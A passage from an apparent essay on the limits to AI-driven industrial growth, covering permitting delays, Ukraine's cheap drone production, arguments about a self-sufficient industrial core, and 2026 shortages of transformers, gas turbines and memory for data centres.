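AI can draft applications and check them for gaps, and regulators could use it to review them. That would save time where approval is slow because staff are overloaded. Deloitte reports that an environmental impact statement in the United States still takes more than two years, and much of that time must be spent on research and writing.

But the approval process also lets neighbours object to a plant and courts hear appeals, and a well-written application doesn't speed up either. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) lists local opposition, along with shortages of labour and equipment, as a threat even to projects backed by large technology companies. Governments could speed up building by removing the rights to object and appeal, but that is a political decision, and a wealthy AI-run industry might meet more resistance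 than a foundry does.

A safety regulator has another reason to be slow if one AI system designs a part, predicts how long it will last and writes the safety case, because the same underlying error could affect all three. An independent test takes time, but it can catch that error.

Governments sometimes move quickly. In 2025 the US energy regulator, FERC, put in place reforms to speed up grid connections and accepted fast-track routes for more than 50 gigawatts of new generation, according to Quartz (2026). It is too early to measure the full effect. But projects that clear the queue then face a shortage of transformers, so faster approval leaves some of them waiting for equipment instead.

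In the foundry example, AI might remove the delays from slow orders, doubts and training, and halve the construction time. The total would fall from 60 months to 24, of which permits and qualification would take 15. Further improvements in planning or robotics could then shorten only the nine months of construction.

### Ukraine's drone makers

Ukraine's makers of small attack drones avoided many of these delays by choosing a product that almost anyone could build. A typical drone costs around $500 and consists of a frame, four motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and a control board. Most of these parts come in standard hobby sizes, so a workshop can switch suppliers within days. Soldiers test new versions at the front and report back within weeks, without a long certification process.

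According to official Ukrainian figures, output of these drones rose from about 20,000 a month at the start of 2024 to about 200,000 a month a year later. Few of the assemblers in this history have raised output tenfold in a year. By early 2025, around 500 companies were making drones of some kind.

The growth depended on China's large existing parts industry. When China tightened its export controls in 2024, motors, batteries and control boards became harder to get. Ukrainian firms began to make more parts themselves, and in March 2025 the company Vyriy delivered a batch of 1,000 drones that it described as built entirely from Ukrainian components. But Ukrainian motors still need strong magnets, and China makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets, so local production moved the dependence on China from motors to the magnets inside them. By 2025, many firms could make more than the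 state could afford to buy, so money limited their output.

The simplicity of these drones limits their performance. The British defence institute RUSI estimated in 2025 that 60–80% of them failed to reach their targets, partly because of jamming. An army can accept that failure rate because it can send five cheap drones to do one job, but an airline needs reliable engines.

A robot for an automated factory probably falls between the two. It needs better gears than a drone does, but if it breaks down in an empty building, nobody gets hurt. AI could extend Ukraine's method by designing robots around common motors and looser tolerances. The robots would need more repairs, but more suppliers could make their parts.

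### Could a few industries grow alone?

An AI-run industrial base might also avoid slow suppliers by not depending on most of the economy. A common argument against expecting very fast growth treats the economy as a pipeline whose slow stages limit total output. On this view, if AI makes 80% of all work instant and free while the other 20% stays as slow as before, output can rise at most fivefold.

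On the opposing view, the economy is a network in which some industries can grow without the rest, provided they buy little from them. During the industrial revolution, factory output grew far more than food production, and farm machinery released workers for the factories. Robot makers don't need ten times as many lawyers or doctors to make ten times as many robots. AI could begin with a core of mines, smelters, machine-tool plants, motor factories and robot makers that sell mainly to one another. The core would buy what it couldn't make, such as advanced chips, from other industries. Raw materials, the speed of its machines and the supply of the goods it buys would then limit its growth.

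Critics reply that industries are too interconnected for a small group to break away from the wider economy. Nearly every industry needs steel, concrete and copper wire, or buys from one that does. To separate, the group would have to make many such basic goods about as cheaply as the rest of the world does, which might require an economy as large and varied as a big country's. Its slowest industry would then hold back the others, just as before.

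This shows that a self-sufficient core would be large, not that it couldn't grow. Most industries need steel, but steelmaking is a small share of the economy, and the core could leave out schools, tourism, restaurants and most shops. The core also doesn't have to be self-sufficient at the start, because a small one can buy steel from existing mills without straining them. Denain and Ho point to Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which he calculated could double in weeks if robot labour were abundant. The design suggests that AI could also simplify some of the staples, though nobody has built the system.

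The network argument is weakest for the few things the core has to buy. As with scarce robot parts, the core can outgrow the supply of an item only until it needs all of that supply. If the core doubles every year and the supply of some chip grows by 20% a year, the core will need the whole supply in about nine years starting from a 1% share, but in less than three starting from 25%. Buying few items therefore helps only if the core is a small customer for each one, or can learn to make it before becoming a large customer. AI companies are already very large customers for advanced memory and processors.

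### Data centres in 2026

The companies building AI data centres have the strongest AI and a great deal of money, but they still have to wait for equipment. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and expected to spend about 75% more in 2026. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation from the same agency (Kauf, 2026), lists the bottlenecks as gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory chips into one unit.

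Estimates of the waits differ. The research firm Wood Mackenzie (2025) surveyed lead times in the second quarter of 2025. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter, summarises the agency's figures from 2026, and Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives shorter waits for transformers:

| Equipment | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers that connect power stations to the grid | 143 weeks on average | Wood Mackenzie, mid-2025 |
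| Other large power transformers | 128 weeks on average | Wood Mackenzie, mid-2025 |
| Switchgear | 44 weeks on average | Wood Mackenzie, mid-2025 |
| Transformers | 2–3 years | *The IEA Weighs in*, 2026 |
| Power transformers | Over 12 months for most, over 24 for the largest | Rystad Energy, 2026 |
| Gas turbines | 5 years | *The IEA Weighs in*, 2026 |
| High-end memory | 1–2 years | *The IEA Weighs in*, 2026 |

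Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* reported in November 2026 that the wait for a large transformer can exceed three years. Dunlop (2026), in *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid*, cites a PwC estimate of up to four years for high-capacity units. The estimates probably differ because of unit size, country and date.

A data-centre building takes about two years to construct, so a developer that orders its transformer when construction starts may have a finished building without power. Buyers respond by ordering before they have a project. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the deal to supply Microsoft with their electricity. Ordering early is sensible for each buyer, but it makes the turbine makers'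 order books harder to trust.

Working around one shortage often leads to another. Developers that can't get a grid connection want to generate power on site, mostly with gas. Turbine orders had already risen by 70% in 2025, the IEA reports, and a site without a grid connection needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand so that it can keep running when a unit fails. Three companies make more than 70% of the world's gas turbines, and some American utilities have had to accept delivery dates in 2030, according to Energy Central's *AI-Driven Demand for Gas Turbines Risks a New Energy Crunch*.

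The materials used to make transformers are also in short supply. Dunlop writes that the mills making the special steel for transformer cores are at capacity. Transformers and cables also need copper. ScottMadden, a consultancy, notes that the price of copper reached a record in May 2026 and that new mines take a long time to develop.

High prices have brought some new capacity. Wood Mackenzie found in *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* that makers' profit margins on power transformers had quadrupled. Rystad expects factories able to make nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of transformers a year to open in 2026. Hitachi Energy is investing more than $1 billion in the United States, but its new plant in South Boston isn't due until 2028, according to pv magazine (2026). Other makers are likely to expand existing factories modestly and build few new ones, according to *The IEA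 Weighs in*, as suppliers do when they suspect that a boom won't last.

The same problem affects memory, which is closer to the AI companies' own business. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the kind that AI processors use, to last until at least the end of 2027. Despite the surge in investment, it also kept its forecast of data centres' electricity use in 2030 close to the one it made a year earlier, because bottlenecks made faster growth less likely.

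Shortages have slowed the boom but not stopped it. The agency tracked specialised AI data centres by satellite and found that their capacity more than tripled in 18 months. Firms with enough money can outbid other customers, which shifts some of the delay to those customers.

This is only partial evidence about a fully automated industrial base. The AI companies buy from the transformer makers but don't run their factories, where people still do much of the work. Most of today's waits also follow from investment decisions that suppliers made before AI could have helped. A model released in autumn 2026 is too recent to have shortened a factory project that began in 2024. Part of the shortage comes from suppliers' doubts about future demand, which a shared plan or a guaranteed order could reduce.

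The first robot factories in an automated industrial base would need transformers, memory and power from the same companies that are short of them now. Owning a very capable AI has not yet enabled any customer to avoid relying on those suppliers.
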